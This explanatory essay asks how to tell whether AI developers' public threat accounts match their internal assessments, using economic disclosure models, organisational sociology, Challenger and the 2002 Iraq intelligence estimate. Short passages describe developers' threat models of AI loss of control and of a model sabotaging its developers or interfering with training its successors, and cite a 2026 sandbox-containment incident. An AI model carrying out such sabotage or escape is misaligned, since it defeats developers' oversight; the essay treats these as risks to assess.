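# Whether an AI Developer's Public Account of a Threat Matches Its Internal Assessment

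## What a stated threat is and what counts as a gap

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, publicly describe the dangers they see in the technology. These descriptions appear in published policies, test reports on new models, testimony to legislatures and documents for investors. Their executives and specialists also record their own views of these dangers in internal memos and risk assessments, and spend money accordingly. The public account may match the internal one, or it may differ because the company overstates a danger, understates it, or talks about one danger while preparing for another.

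A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, how, how likely and severe the harm is, and when it might happen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term for "the specific ways that models might pose threats". An organisation's public threat framing is the threat model it presents to outsiders. Its internal assessment is the threat model that it records in its own documents or that its decision-makers hold.

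A planning assumption is what would have to be true about a threat for the organisation's budgets, schedules and security measures to make sense. For example, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk. That is a statement about preparation, and a company can prepare for a dangerous model without expecting one, much as a householder buys fire insurance without expecting a fire.

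### The threats, and the documents that name them

Developers' public accounts of threats are mostly about misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and the manipulation of public opinion. It also covers loss of control, where AI systems act against their developers' intent in ways the developers cannot stop or correct. Anthropic describes a more specific version, in which an AI system with access to sensitive assets, and on which people rely heavily, carries out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to matter soonest inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors.

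Developers also fear that a rival company or state will get ahead. Anthropic gives this as its reason for not promising to meet its strictest safety recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet.

Rivalry is much harder to find in the formal lists. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tabulated the threat models of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common entries. Meta covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while xAI covered malicious use and loss of control. None of the twelve had an entry for a competitor's lead, so someone who reads only these lists will learn very little about the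 competitor a company fears.

METR's table lists frontier safety policies, which are developers' published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The first appeared in September 2023, and companies give them different names. The rules are mostly conditional. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which the developer adds security measures, real-time monitoring and limits on deployment if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction.

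A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to release. It commits to analysing the risk that remains after safeguards for each threat model, then assessing the overall risk and explaining whether the benefits justify it. A system card is narrower. The developer publishes it with a particular model and describes the tests, safeguards and known limitations. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, identifies the risk report's overall assessment as its main advance on a system card.

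Risk reports are also useful because they exist in several versions. Anthropic promises the unredacted text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one to all staff with regular clearance, and it publishes a version for everyone else. In February 2026, it described its publication on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6 as the "external-facing version" (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's framework likewise serves, for European purposes, as the public summary of a fuller document. In these cases, outsiders at least know that an internal text exists and roughly what is in it.

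### Comparing field by field

The claim "They are more worried in private" is too vague to check without breaking the threat model down into cause, route, likelihood, severity, timing and remedy. The remedy is not strictly part of the threat, but it is included because companies rarely describe a danger in public without also requesting something or reassuring people, and because the remedy a company actually works on is a good clue to the threat it has in mind.

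Take the middle of OpenAI's three tiers for chemical and biological weapons:

- **Cause:** a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background.
- **Route:** help from the model, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat.
- **Severity:** OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.
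- **Remedy:** OpenAI holds the model back until safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level.
- **Likelihood and timing:** blank. OpenAI says that it estimates the probability of such harms, but the tier carries neither a number nor a date.

Omissions like these are common. Bengio and colleagues observe that frontier safety policies, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

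Vague wording makes a gap almost impossible to demonstrate. If a chief executive says that an attack "could" happen, that statement is as consistent with an internal estimate of one in a thousand as with an estimate of one in three. Finding no contradiction in such a case is weak evidence that the public account matches the internal assessment.

Even where both accounts fill in a field, the entries may refer to different things. Anthropic distinguishes the absolute risk of its models from their marginal risk, which is the risk they add given that other developers' models exist. A company can sincerely believe both that its own model adds little danger and that models of this kind are very dangerous. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. An internal note reading "we doubt this model can do it" would therefore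 not contradict that decision.

### Three kinds of gap

A gap is a material difference between a developer's public account of a threat and its internal assessment at the same time. A difference is material if it is large enough to matter to someone who relies on the public account. For example, a legislator who saw the internal assessment would draft a different bill, or an investor would pay a different price.

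Threat inflation is presenting a threat as more likely, severe or imminent than the internal assessment supports, and understatement is presenting it as less so. A company can do both in one speech, for instance by exaggerating what models will do in five years while leaving out what its current model did in last month's tests.

Substitution is naming one threat in public while planning mainly around another. Every number in the public account may be accurate, so checking only likelihood and severity will not reveal it. A reader can detect it when the remedy does not fit the stated threat. For example, suppose a company says it fears terrorists stealing its model but spends nearly all its security budget on keeping research plans from a competitor. The stated fear may be real, but the plan is mainly a response to the competitor.

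### Whose assessment

This comparison requires an internal assessment, but an organisation has no single belief. Anthropic's procedure for risk reports shows how several views can exist at once. Specialists assess the risks and write a draft, which colleagues criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They send the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The approved text is the official assessment, but the feedback may contain objections that the text omits, and the chief executive may privately hold a third view.

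OpenAI also divides the work. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which METR quotes, a Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), also from OpenAI, says a board committee may oversee the resulting safety decisions.

"What the company really thinks" could refer to at least four things: the official assessment, the leaders' views, the staff's views, and the planning assumptions. These can differ without anyone being dishonest. For example, OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models with no live internet access, partly because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (a model's trained disposition to behave as intended) to prevent harm. The precaution makes sense only if a model in training might do damage outside its training environment. But we cannot infer from it how many OpenAI researchers think such damage is likely, or whether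 the chief executive does. Anyone who alleges a gap has to say which of the four the public statement differs from.

### Differences that are not gaps

Simplification is the difference most often mistaken for a gap. A spokesperson might say "build a weapon" where the internal document lists eleven laboratory steps. This omission counts as a gap only if restoring the missing detail would change a lay reader's conclusion.

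A developer's assessment can also change after it makes a public statement. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack capability. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company had run more evaluations and now believed that Astra did meet it. The difference between the August statement and the September belief is not itself a gap. There would be a gap only if the company's decision-makers had already concluded in August that Astra met the threshold.

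Stelling and colleagues point out that without published change logs, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakened commitments. Anthropic keeps a dated log, and in May 2026 it recorded a revision of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. But a log shows only when the public text changed, and the internal view may have changed earlier.

Redaction for security makes the public text deliberately different from the internal one, usually for innocent reasons. Anthropic lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy among its reasons for cutting material, and it undertakes to disclose that each cut exists. Most such cuts should fall on the route, since an attacker would want those details. Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" when readers of the public version can no longer meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions,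 which is a sensible place to draw the line. A cut that large could conceal a gap, but it does not prove that one exists.

Staff can also disagree honestly about a threat. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. When an assessment depends that much on judgement, competent colleagues will read the same test results differently. A leaked message from one worried engineer therefore shows a gap only if the official assessment or the decision-makers shared the worry, or if the company had told the public that nobody inside disagreed.

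An internal assessment can also be wrong. OpenAI says that a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed why it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) alone to contain highly capable models. If OpenAI had believed beforehand that a sandbox was enough, and had said so, that would have been a failure of judgement, but there would have been no gap between its public account and its internal assessment.

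### An invented example

Larkfield is a hypothetical AI developer. On 4 March its chief executive tells reporters that within two years a person with no scientific training could use a model like Larkfield's to make a biological weapon and kill thousands. She adds that Larkfield's safeguards block such requests today, and that governments should license models this powerful. On 19 March the head of risk circulates a memo that the chief executive has approved and that draws on tests that ended in February.

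| Field | Press statement | Internal memo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A person with no scientific training | Small teams with laboratory experience | Threat inflation |
| Route | The model helps to make a weapon | The model corrects errors in two named laboratory procedures | Simplification and security omission; no gap |
| Likelihood | "Could" | One in 500 over two years, for experienced teams | Too vague to compare |
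| Severity | Thousands of deaths | Thousands of deaths | Match |
| Timing | Within two years | At least five years away for untrained people | Threat inflation |
| Remedy | Safeguards that work today; licensing | Testers beat the safeguards in 4 of 10 attempts; 40 engineers move from safeguards to the next release, to beat a rival's launch | Understatement; possibly substitution |

Larkfield's press office might defend "no scientific training" as shorthand for "not a weapons expert". That would be fair if the memo treated the two groups alike, but it distinguishes people with laboratory experience from people without it, and the second group is far larger. The entries for cause and timing record the same exaggeration about when untrained people become dangerous, so a careful critic would count it once.

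The memo came fifteen days after the statement, so the chief executive could say that she changed her mind in between. Whether that explanation is credible depends on when she saw the February results. If she first read them on 10 March, her statement was honest when she made it, and there is a gap only if she repeats it in April.

The claim about safeguards is an understatement on the same condition, that she knew of the test results when she spoke. Substitution is harder to establish. Moving 40 engineers shows that Larkfield put the rival's launch ahead of safeguards in that decision, but a company can fear both a competitor and a bioweapon. Showing which fear Larkfield mainly plans around would require the rest of the budget and the release schedule.

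Suppose that eighteen months later an untrained person makes a weapon with a model's help, so the press statement turns out to be right and the memo wrong. The statement would still count as threat inflation if the chief executive had read the February results before she spoke, because she claimed more than her company's assessment supported at the time.

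## Why public and internal accounts of a threat come apart

Economists, political scientists and sociologists have each described ways an organisation's public account can come to differ from its internal one. When a chief executive says more in public than her company's own memo supports, lying is the obvious explanation, but some of the others don't require anyone to lie. Outsiders have reason to care which explanation applies, because each leaves different evidence.

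### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and the listener cannot check it. A developer's warning about what AI models will do in five years is an example. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*, in which an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. They found that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's cannot credibly convey the exact truth, but can convey which of several ranges it falls in.

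A 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through a simple case of an adviser and a decision-maker that also applies to a developer and the public. Let t be the true seriousness of a threat on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer knows t, while the public knows only that every value is equally likely. The public chooses a level of precaution y and wants it to match the threat, so its loss is (y − t)². The developer's loss is (y − t − b)², where the bias b is how much more precaution it always wants than the public would choose if the public knew t. The public knows b. The developer might want more precaution because strict rules would hurt smaller rivals more, or because it cares more about safety than the public does, but the mathematics is the same either way.

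Complete honesty does not last in this model. If the public believed every report, the developer would report t + b and get exactly the precaution it wanted. The public would realise this and stop taking the reports at face value.

Coarser reports can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", depending on whether t is below or above some cut-point. The public assumes the middle of the lower range when it hears "low" and the middle of the upper range when it hears "high". The developer will use the words as intended only if it is indifferent between them when t is exactly at the cut-point. That happens when the precaution it would like there is halfway between the public's two responses, which puts the cut-point at 1/2 − 2b. With more than two messages, the same reasoning makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. The upper ranges have to be wide to deter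 exaggeration, because a developer that says "high" when t is just below the cut-point gets more precaution than even it wanted.

With a bias of 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the last. Three ranges fill the scale if the shortest is 2/15 long, which puts the cut-points at 2/15 and 7/15. Four ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long, so the public can believe at most three messages.

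| Message | True seriousness | Precaution the public takes |
|---|---|---|
| "Minor" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Moderate" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Severe" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

These three words still remove about four-fifths of the public's uncertainty, measured as variance. But communication deteriorates quickly as the bias grows. The developer can convey three distinct messages only if the bias is below 1/12, and two only if it is below 1/4. At 1/4 or more, the developer's statements convey nothing, and the public does best to ignore them.

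A company may also want the public to take less precaution than the facts warrant. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, solves the case of a sender with a downward bias, and his formula gives the mirror image of the result for an upward bias. With a downward bias of 0.05, the cut-points are 8/15 and 13/15, so the shortest range is at the top. A company known for playing threats down can therefore be fairly precise about a severe threat, just as one known for alarm can be about a minor threat. This formalizes the familiar rule that admissions against interest deserve more weight.

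In this model nobody is fooled, because the public knows the bias and adjusts for it. The words have no fixed meaning, and Dean points out that the names of football teams would work as well. If "severe" is a company's usual word for anything above 0.47, an internal estimate of 0.5 does not contradict it. But when part of the audience does not know this usage, what they understand can differ from the internal estimate. A reporter who has heard twenty such warnings will discount the next one, while a newly elected legislator may take it literally.

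If a company's public account is cheap talk, its internal documents should therefore be more precise than its public statements, and the public statements should be vaguest in the direction the company favors. Vague public wording proves little by itself, because the internal documents may be just as vague.

The model assumes that the public knows which way the company is biased. This is an obvious weakness here, because an AI developer might want strict rules for its competitors, light rules for itself and excited investors, all at once. The model also covers only statements that cost nothing to make. A developer that delays a profitable release because of a threat has sent a costly signal, which can be credible even when its statements are not.

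### Silence

Outsiders can check some facts about a threat. If a developer publishes a test result with its method and data, outsiders can repeat the test, so publishing a false figure would be risky. The developer can still publish nothing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes this as the other main branch of the theory, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently concluded that withholding information should not work. Milgrom's buyers assume that anything a salesman leaves out is unfavourable to his product. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, illustrates the reasoning with a firm for sale, and the same arithmetic applies to a developer that wants outsiders to think its model is safe. Suppose that safety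 scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that outsiders at first assume a silent developer has the average score, 1/2. Every developer with a higher score will then publish it. Outsiders conclude that a silent developer must have a score between 0 and 1/2, with an average of 1/4. Developers with scores between 1/4 and 1/2 then publish too, and the average outsiders assume falls to 1/8. The process stops only when outsiders assume that a silent developer has a score of 0, and every developer with a higher score has published it.

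According to Jiang, this unravelling requires that disclosure be free and that outsiders know the developer has the information. Neither condition holds reliably for AI threats.

The first reason a developer might stay silent is the cost of publishing. In the model Smith presents in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a sender publishes only if the gain over staying silent exceeds that cost. If publishing costs the equivalent of 0.1 on the safety scale, every developer with a score below 0.2 stays silent, and outsiders correctly put the average score of silent developers at 0.1. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes. Smith notes a common criticism of the model, that the cost does not depend on what there is to disclose. For dangerous capabilities, the cost surely does depend on it. A detailed report on how an AI model helped someone make a pathogen is most useful to an attacker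 when the help was good, so the results the public most needs to know about are also the hardest to publish responsibly.

Silence protects a developer even more if outsiders think it may have no result, because they then cannot assume the worst. Let p be the chance that the developer has nothing to report. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Smith's formula implies that informed developers stay silent below a cut-off of √p/(1 + √p), and that outsiders treat silence as if it were a score at that cut-off. When p is 10%, the cut-off is about 0.24, so a developer with a bad score of 0.05 can stay silent and outsiders will treat it as if it had scored 0.24. When p is 50%, the cut-off rises to 0.41.

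Inconclusive tests have the same effect. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, so buyers cannot tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Evaluations of AI models are often inconclusive too, as Anthropic found when it had difficulty ruling out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research. An inconclusive test will therefore usually be a plausible explanation for a developer's silence.

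Outsiders learn something just from knowing that a test took place. They can infer little if a developer publishes nothing about loss of control, but if it lists ten completed tests and gives results for only nine, they should worry about the tenth. A developer may anticipate this and decide not to run the tenth test. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) mentions earlier theoretical work in which sellers avoid gathering data on quality so that nobody can demand it later. In that case, the public account matches the internal assessment because neither contains the information, though the developer may well have been negligent.

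It is also not always clear what counts as bad news. The unravelling argument assumes that senders agree on a ranking from best to worst, but a frightening test result can please an investor who sees a powerful product and alarm a regulator. In *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Philip Bond and Yao Zeng argue that a cautious sender who does not know what its audience wants will disclose moderate information and withhold extreme information, because audiences disagree most about the extremes and disclosing them is therefore risky. Applied to AI developers, this predicts detailed reports on moderate dangers and little about trivial or enormous ones.

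Even where the theory's conditions hold, people do not behave as it predicts. In an experiment by Jin and colleagues, senders saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or withhold it from receivers, who had to guess it. Senders earned more when receivers guessed high, and receivers earned more for accuracy. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 withheld it, and they profited because receivers guessed too high. Forty-five rounds of practice did not correct this unless subjects were told the true number immediately after each round. Many people who withheld strategically as senders still guessed too high as receivers. If people need immediate feedback to learn how suspicious to be of silence in a five-number game, the public is unlikely to learn this about catastrophes that are rare or have not yet happened.

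Smith notes, however, that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. So an unflattering result in a system card doesn't prove that the developer left out something worse. Selective silence is possible even if every published sentence is true. Someone can detect it by recovering the full list of results that existed on the publication date and finding that the omitted ones are worse, on the whole, than the published ones.

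### Threat inflation in politics

Political scientists have mostly studied exaggeration by governments, which also have the advantage of controlling much of the evidence. In principle, journalists, independent experts and opposition politicians test a government's claims and expose the weak ones. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) asked why this did not happen in the United States before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He argued that the administration could choose which intelligence to release, that people trusted a president more than his critics on foreign policy, and that the press and the opposition did little to challenge him. The attacks of September 2001 had also made the public more willing to believe in new dangers.

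Public and internal accounts diverge when an official who already favours a policy presents ambiguous evidence to an audience that cannot see the files, and leaves out the doubts. Kaufmann's signs of this include claims beyond anything disinterested experts would find plausible, worst-case readings of several unrelated questions at once, and less scrutiny of alarming evidence than of reassuring evidence. Another sign is circular reasoning, such as inferring weapons from hostile intentions and then inferring the intentions from the weapons.

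The pattern across unrelated questions is the most useful of these for an outsider, because a single overstatement could be an accident. If honest mistakes were equally likely to overstate or understate the threat, a speech that differed from its source documents on six separate points would overstate it on all six only once in 64 times. This calculation fails if the mistakes share a cause, such as a house rule that speeches always give the upper end of a range, so the critic has to rule that out.

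Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. Under this definition, a speaker's claims are compared with a neutral analyst's view rather than with the speaker's own assessment. An executive with extreme views could therefore be inflating a threat while saying exactly what she and her company believe. The definition is also hard to apply to AI, because disinterested analysts disagree enormously about the danger. Whether a company's public statements match its internal files has a definite answer, though finding it requires access to those files.

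AI developers resemble Kaufmann's government in some respects. They control access to unreleased models, choose which results to publish, and employ many of the people best able to check their claims. Unlike that government, they cannot classify documents, their employees can leave for a rival, and they have competitors. But competitors have no reason to correct an exaggeration that benefits them all. A company could also use its control of the evidence to understate a danger, perhaps to avoid regulation or a fall in its valuation.

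Deliberate inflation should be visible in successive drafts. For example, a writer might delete "we have low confidence that", or change "experienced teams" to "anyone", after reading a document that supports the original wording. Such drafts are unusually strong evidence because they show what the writer knew when making the change.

### Decoupling and organised hypocrisy

In the explanations so far, the speaker knows more than the audience and chooses what to tell it. Sociologists have also described organisations whose public account and daily practice differ without anyone making that choice.

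Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them, and that these structures may do little to help the work. A hospital or school needs the expected departments, procedures and titles to seem legitimate, but these can obstruct the people doing the job. Organisations cope by decoupling, which means letting the actual work differ from the formal structure. Managers state goals vaguely, avoid close inspection and assume in good faith that everyone is doing their part.

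Brunsson (1989), in *The Organization of Hypocrisy*, divided what organisations produce into talk, decisions and actions. When different groups make conflicting demands, an organisation can satisfy one with a speech, another with a formal decision and a third with its actions. Brunsson called this inconsistency hypocrisy, without assuming that any individual was being dishonest. He also saw that talk can compensate for action, because a promise may relieve the pressure to do the thing promised. Organisations that speak most earnestly about a danger may therefore be among those doing least about it.

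Legislators and many of a frontier AI developer's own staff want caution, while its customers want reliable products and its investors want growth. Its policy team might write a sincere account of the risk that models will sabotage their own developers, and its board might approve a programme to guard against it. The infrastructure team, which has never read the account, might then give a new model broad access to internal systems because engineers are waiting for it. Both teams would be acting in good faith, but the access rules would treat the model as trustworthy when the public account says it may not be.

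Investigators in such a company will find a policy that operational documents never cite, an approved programme with no staff, and a budget that would be the same if the threat did not exist. They will not find an email showing a plan to mislead, because nobody coordinated the inconsistency, and different departments will hold the conflicting evidence.

Decoupling may explain too much, because almost any organisation is inconsistent somewhere and a critic can always find an example. Some inconsistencies are only delays, as when a company publishes a safety policy before it has built the systems to carry it out. Even if an inconsistency began innocently, a senior executive who has read a report setting out the contradiction and continues to make the same public statements knows that they are misleading.

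### Bad news on its way up

A leader can also sincerely give an account that her own engineers would reject, because she has not been told what they know. The standard example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, which Vaughan (1996) reconstructed in *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the seals that the design did not allow for. Each time they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and the damage gradually came to seem ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The evening before the launch, very cold weather was forecast, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA managers challenged their evidence,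 and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch. The senior officials who gave the final permission never heard about the objection.

Vaughan found that the managers had followed the reporting rules as they understood them. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Thiokol had first recommended against launch but later recommended it, so the managers below the top saw no need to report the first recommendation.

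The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, wrote in his appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and management the lower ones. Three layers of management that each cut an estimate to a tenth would produce a difference that large without a large distortion by anyone.

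Filtering can also make a danger look larger. In a company that rewards people for discovering alarming behaviour in its models, a team that wants more staff has reason to report its most frightening result to senior management and leave out the dull ones. Whether filtering exaggerates or understates the danger depends on what each level of the company thinks the next one wants to hear.

Leaders can also filter information themselves as they take it in. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment in which pairs of students read the same file from a real lawsuit, with one assigned to argue for the injured plaintiff and the other for the defendant. When asked what the judge had awarded, those arguing for the plaintiff guessed considerably higher than those arguing for the defendant, even though they were paid for guessing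 correctly. The difference was much smaller among pairs who learned their roles only after reading the file, which suggests that people's interests affected how they took in the evidence.

Motivated belief of this sort is easy to imagine in an AI company. A chief executive has an interest in believing that the technology is dangerous enough to make her work historic, that her rivals are reckless, and that the safest course is therefore for her to stay ahead of them. All of this may be true, but she would probably believe it even if it weren't, and she would say the same things in private as in public. Her private messages would then match her public statements, and only a comparison with the views of the people who ran the tests would reveal a discrepancy.

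The record may still show signs of filtering or motivated belief. When filtering occurs, a warning weakens from one document to the next, from an engineer's "do not proceed" to a manager's "some concerns, under review" to a green box on the board's summary. Motivated belief shows in which results the company scrutinizes. If it repeats the tests whose results it dislikes and accepts the others at once, its final assessment will lean the way it hoped, even if every test was competent. A developer can reduce the problem by setting its danger thresholds before it sees any results, for the same reason that the students did better when they read the file first.

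### Telling the mechanisms apart

| Mechanism | Public account | What the files should show | Intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Broad words, broadest on the side the company favours | More exact estimates than the public heard | Not required |
| Silence | True, but incomplete | Known results missing, mostly unfavourable ones | Common, though security can be the motive |
| Threat inflation | Doubts removed, errors all in one direction | Drafts that grow stronger while the evidence does not | Usual |
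| Decoupling | Sincere commitments | Budgets and operating rules that ignore them | None at first |
| Filtering and motivated belief | Leaders repeat what they say in private | Warnings that fade on the way up; retests of unwelcome results | None towards the public |

Intent matters most for assigning blame, but it also affects what would bring the public and internal accounts into line. A penalty for false statements may deter an executive from making a draft's claims stronger than she knows the evidence supports. It won't deter an executive who hasn't seen the evidence, and it may lead her to avoid seeing it.

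Real cases will often combine several mechanisms. For example, a manager might soften a memo, and the chief executive might then pick the most useful sentence from what is left. Documents from a single day may fit two or three rows of the table equally well, so it helps to look at what happens after someone shows the speaker the contrary evidence.

Suppose that the head of risk at Larkfield, the invented developer, uses the February test results to show the chief executive that people without training are at least five years from being able to make a weapon. If she hadn't heard this before, she will correct her next speech. If she is attached to her belief, she will find fault with the tests and order new ones. If she was inflating the threat, she will agree with him in private and tell reporters "two years" again in April. She might also switch to "before long", which commits her to nothing,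 or stop mentioning the timing. If the company's public statements are decoupled from its work, she will accept the results and announce a new biosecurity initiative, while the 40 engineers keep working on the next release.

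## How secret and public versions of government threat estimates differed

The most direct way to test a public account of a threat is to compare it with a secret account the same organisation wrote at the same time. Outsiders can rarely do this with an AI company, but they can with some governments. The best-known example is the pair of documents on Iraq's weapons that American intelligence agencies produced in October 2002, five months before the invasion.

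### The estimate and the white paper

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgement. In September 2002, senators asked for one on Iraq because Congress was about to vote on whether to authorise war. According to the British Iraq Inquiry, the agencies finished the secret estimate on 1 October and the CIA issued a public "white paper" on 4 October. Any difference between the two is unlikely to reflect a change in the agencies' views, since only three days separated them.

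The White House released parts of the secret text in July 2003. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints them in a table beside the key judgements from the CIA's white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002).

| Subject | Secret estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of knowledge | "We lack specific information on many key aspects" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
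| Chemical stocks | "Little specific information"; probably at least 100 tons, possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Chemical production | "We assess" that it has restarted | It has restarted |
| Biological weapons | Iraq could deliver them by bomb, missile, sprayer or covert operative | The same, "including potentially against the US Homeland" |
| Drones | Probably for biological weapons; Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts believe" they are probably for biological weapons |
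| First nuclear weapon, without foreign material | Probably not until 2007 to 2009 | Probably not until "the last half of the decade" |

The first row contains the most misleading change. Both the secret estimate and the white paper's key judgements included the charge that Iraq was concealing its weapons work, but only the secret estimate included the analysts' admission of how little they knew. Without that admission, the white paper gave the impression that the analysts knew Iraq was hiding weapons, when in fact they lacked information about them.

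The Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 report on the prewar intelligence included a section on these differences. The committee concluded that removing the caveats "misrepresented their judgments to the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. Its vice-chairman, the Democratic senator John D. Rockefeller IV, said the changes "broke all in one direction".

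Where the secret key judgements and those in the public white paper covered the same point, the public wording was usually more alarming. But the white paper's key judgements left out two claims in the secret version, which gave even odds that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme and said that Iraq had probably genetically engineered biological agents. The white paper's main text also gave the full range of 100 to 500 tons for chemical stocks.

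In the secret estimate, the agencies also expressed high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but low confidence about whether Saddam Hussein would attack the United States or share such weapons with al-Qaida. They thought he was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being. None of this appeared in the white paper's key judgements. The added phrase about the US homeland had some basis in the secret text, which discussed attacks there if Saddam feared for his regime's survival, but the public version dropped that condition.

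### The dispute over the aluminium tubes

Iraq had been trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought it wanted them for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs, and called the attempted purchases "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme.

The Energy Department agreed that Iraq was reviving the programme but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) doubted both claims. It accepted the Energy Department experts' view that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and thought they were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. INR pointed to the very large quantities, the way the Iraqis had tested the tubes, and how little effort they had made to keep the purchases secret. It also saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons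 programme.

The white paper disclosed a dispute about the tubes. It stated that all the experts agreed the tubes "could be used" in centrifuges, that most thought this was their purpose, and that "some" believed they were for conventional weapons. But readers could not tell that "some" included the Energy Department, whose technical experts had studied this question. The white paper also did not say that INR doubted the wider programme, although the phrase "most analysts" implied that some analysts did.

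The Los Angeles Times reported that the public version also left out who had dissented about the drones. The Air Force's intelligence director had objected that the small aircraft were probably for reconnaissance, and the Senate committee complained that the public could not know that the agency mainly responsible for analysing drones disagreed. Leaving out names can make a disagreement between specialists look like a few people holding out against a majority.

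### Counting the caveats

Officials told the Senate committee's staff that they had removed phrases such as "we assess" for stylistic reasons, because the white paper would represent the whole government and "we" no longer seemed appropriate. This explanation is plausible, and readers can test it by checking what happened to each phrase.

"We judge" or "we assess" appears eight times in the released key judgements of the secret estimate:

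- Five times, the white paper made the same or a similar claim as a plain fact. All five claims were alarming.
- Twice, the drafters replaced the phrase with "probably". One of these claims was alarming, that Iraq had chemical agents for missile warheads. The other was reassuring, that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon.
- Once, the whole sentence disappeared.

The drafters could keep a caveat without using "we", as they did with "probably" and, elsewhere, with "most analysts assess". Style alone therefore doesn't explain the five plain statements. But only one of the eight claims was reassuring, which is too few to show that the drafters treated reassuring claims differently. Style also can't explain the added words about the homeland. When the committee asked George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, and the official who had overseen the estimate, neither knew who had inserted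 the words.

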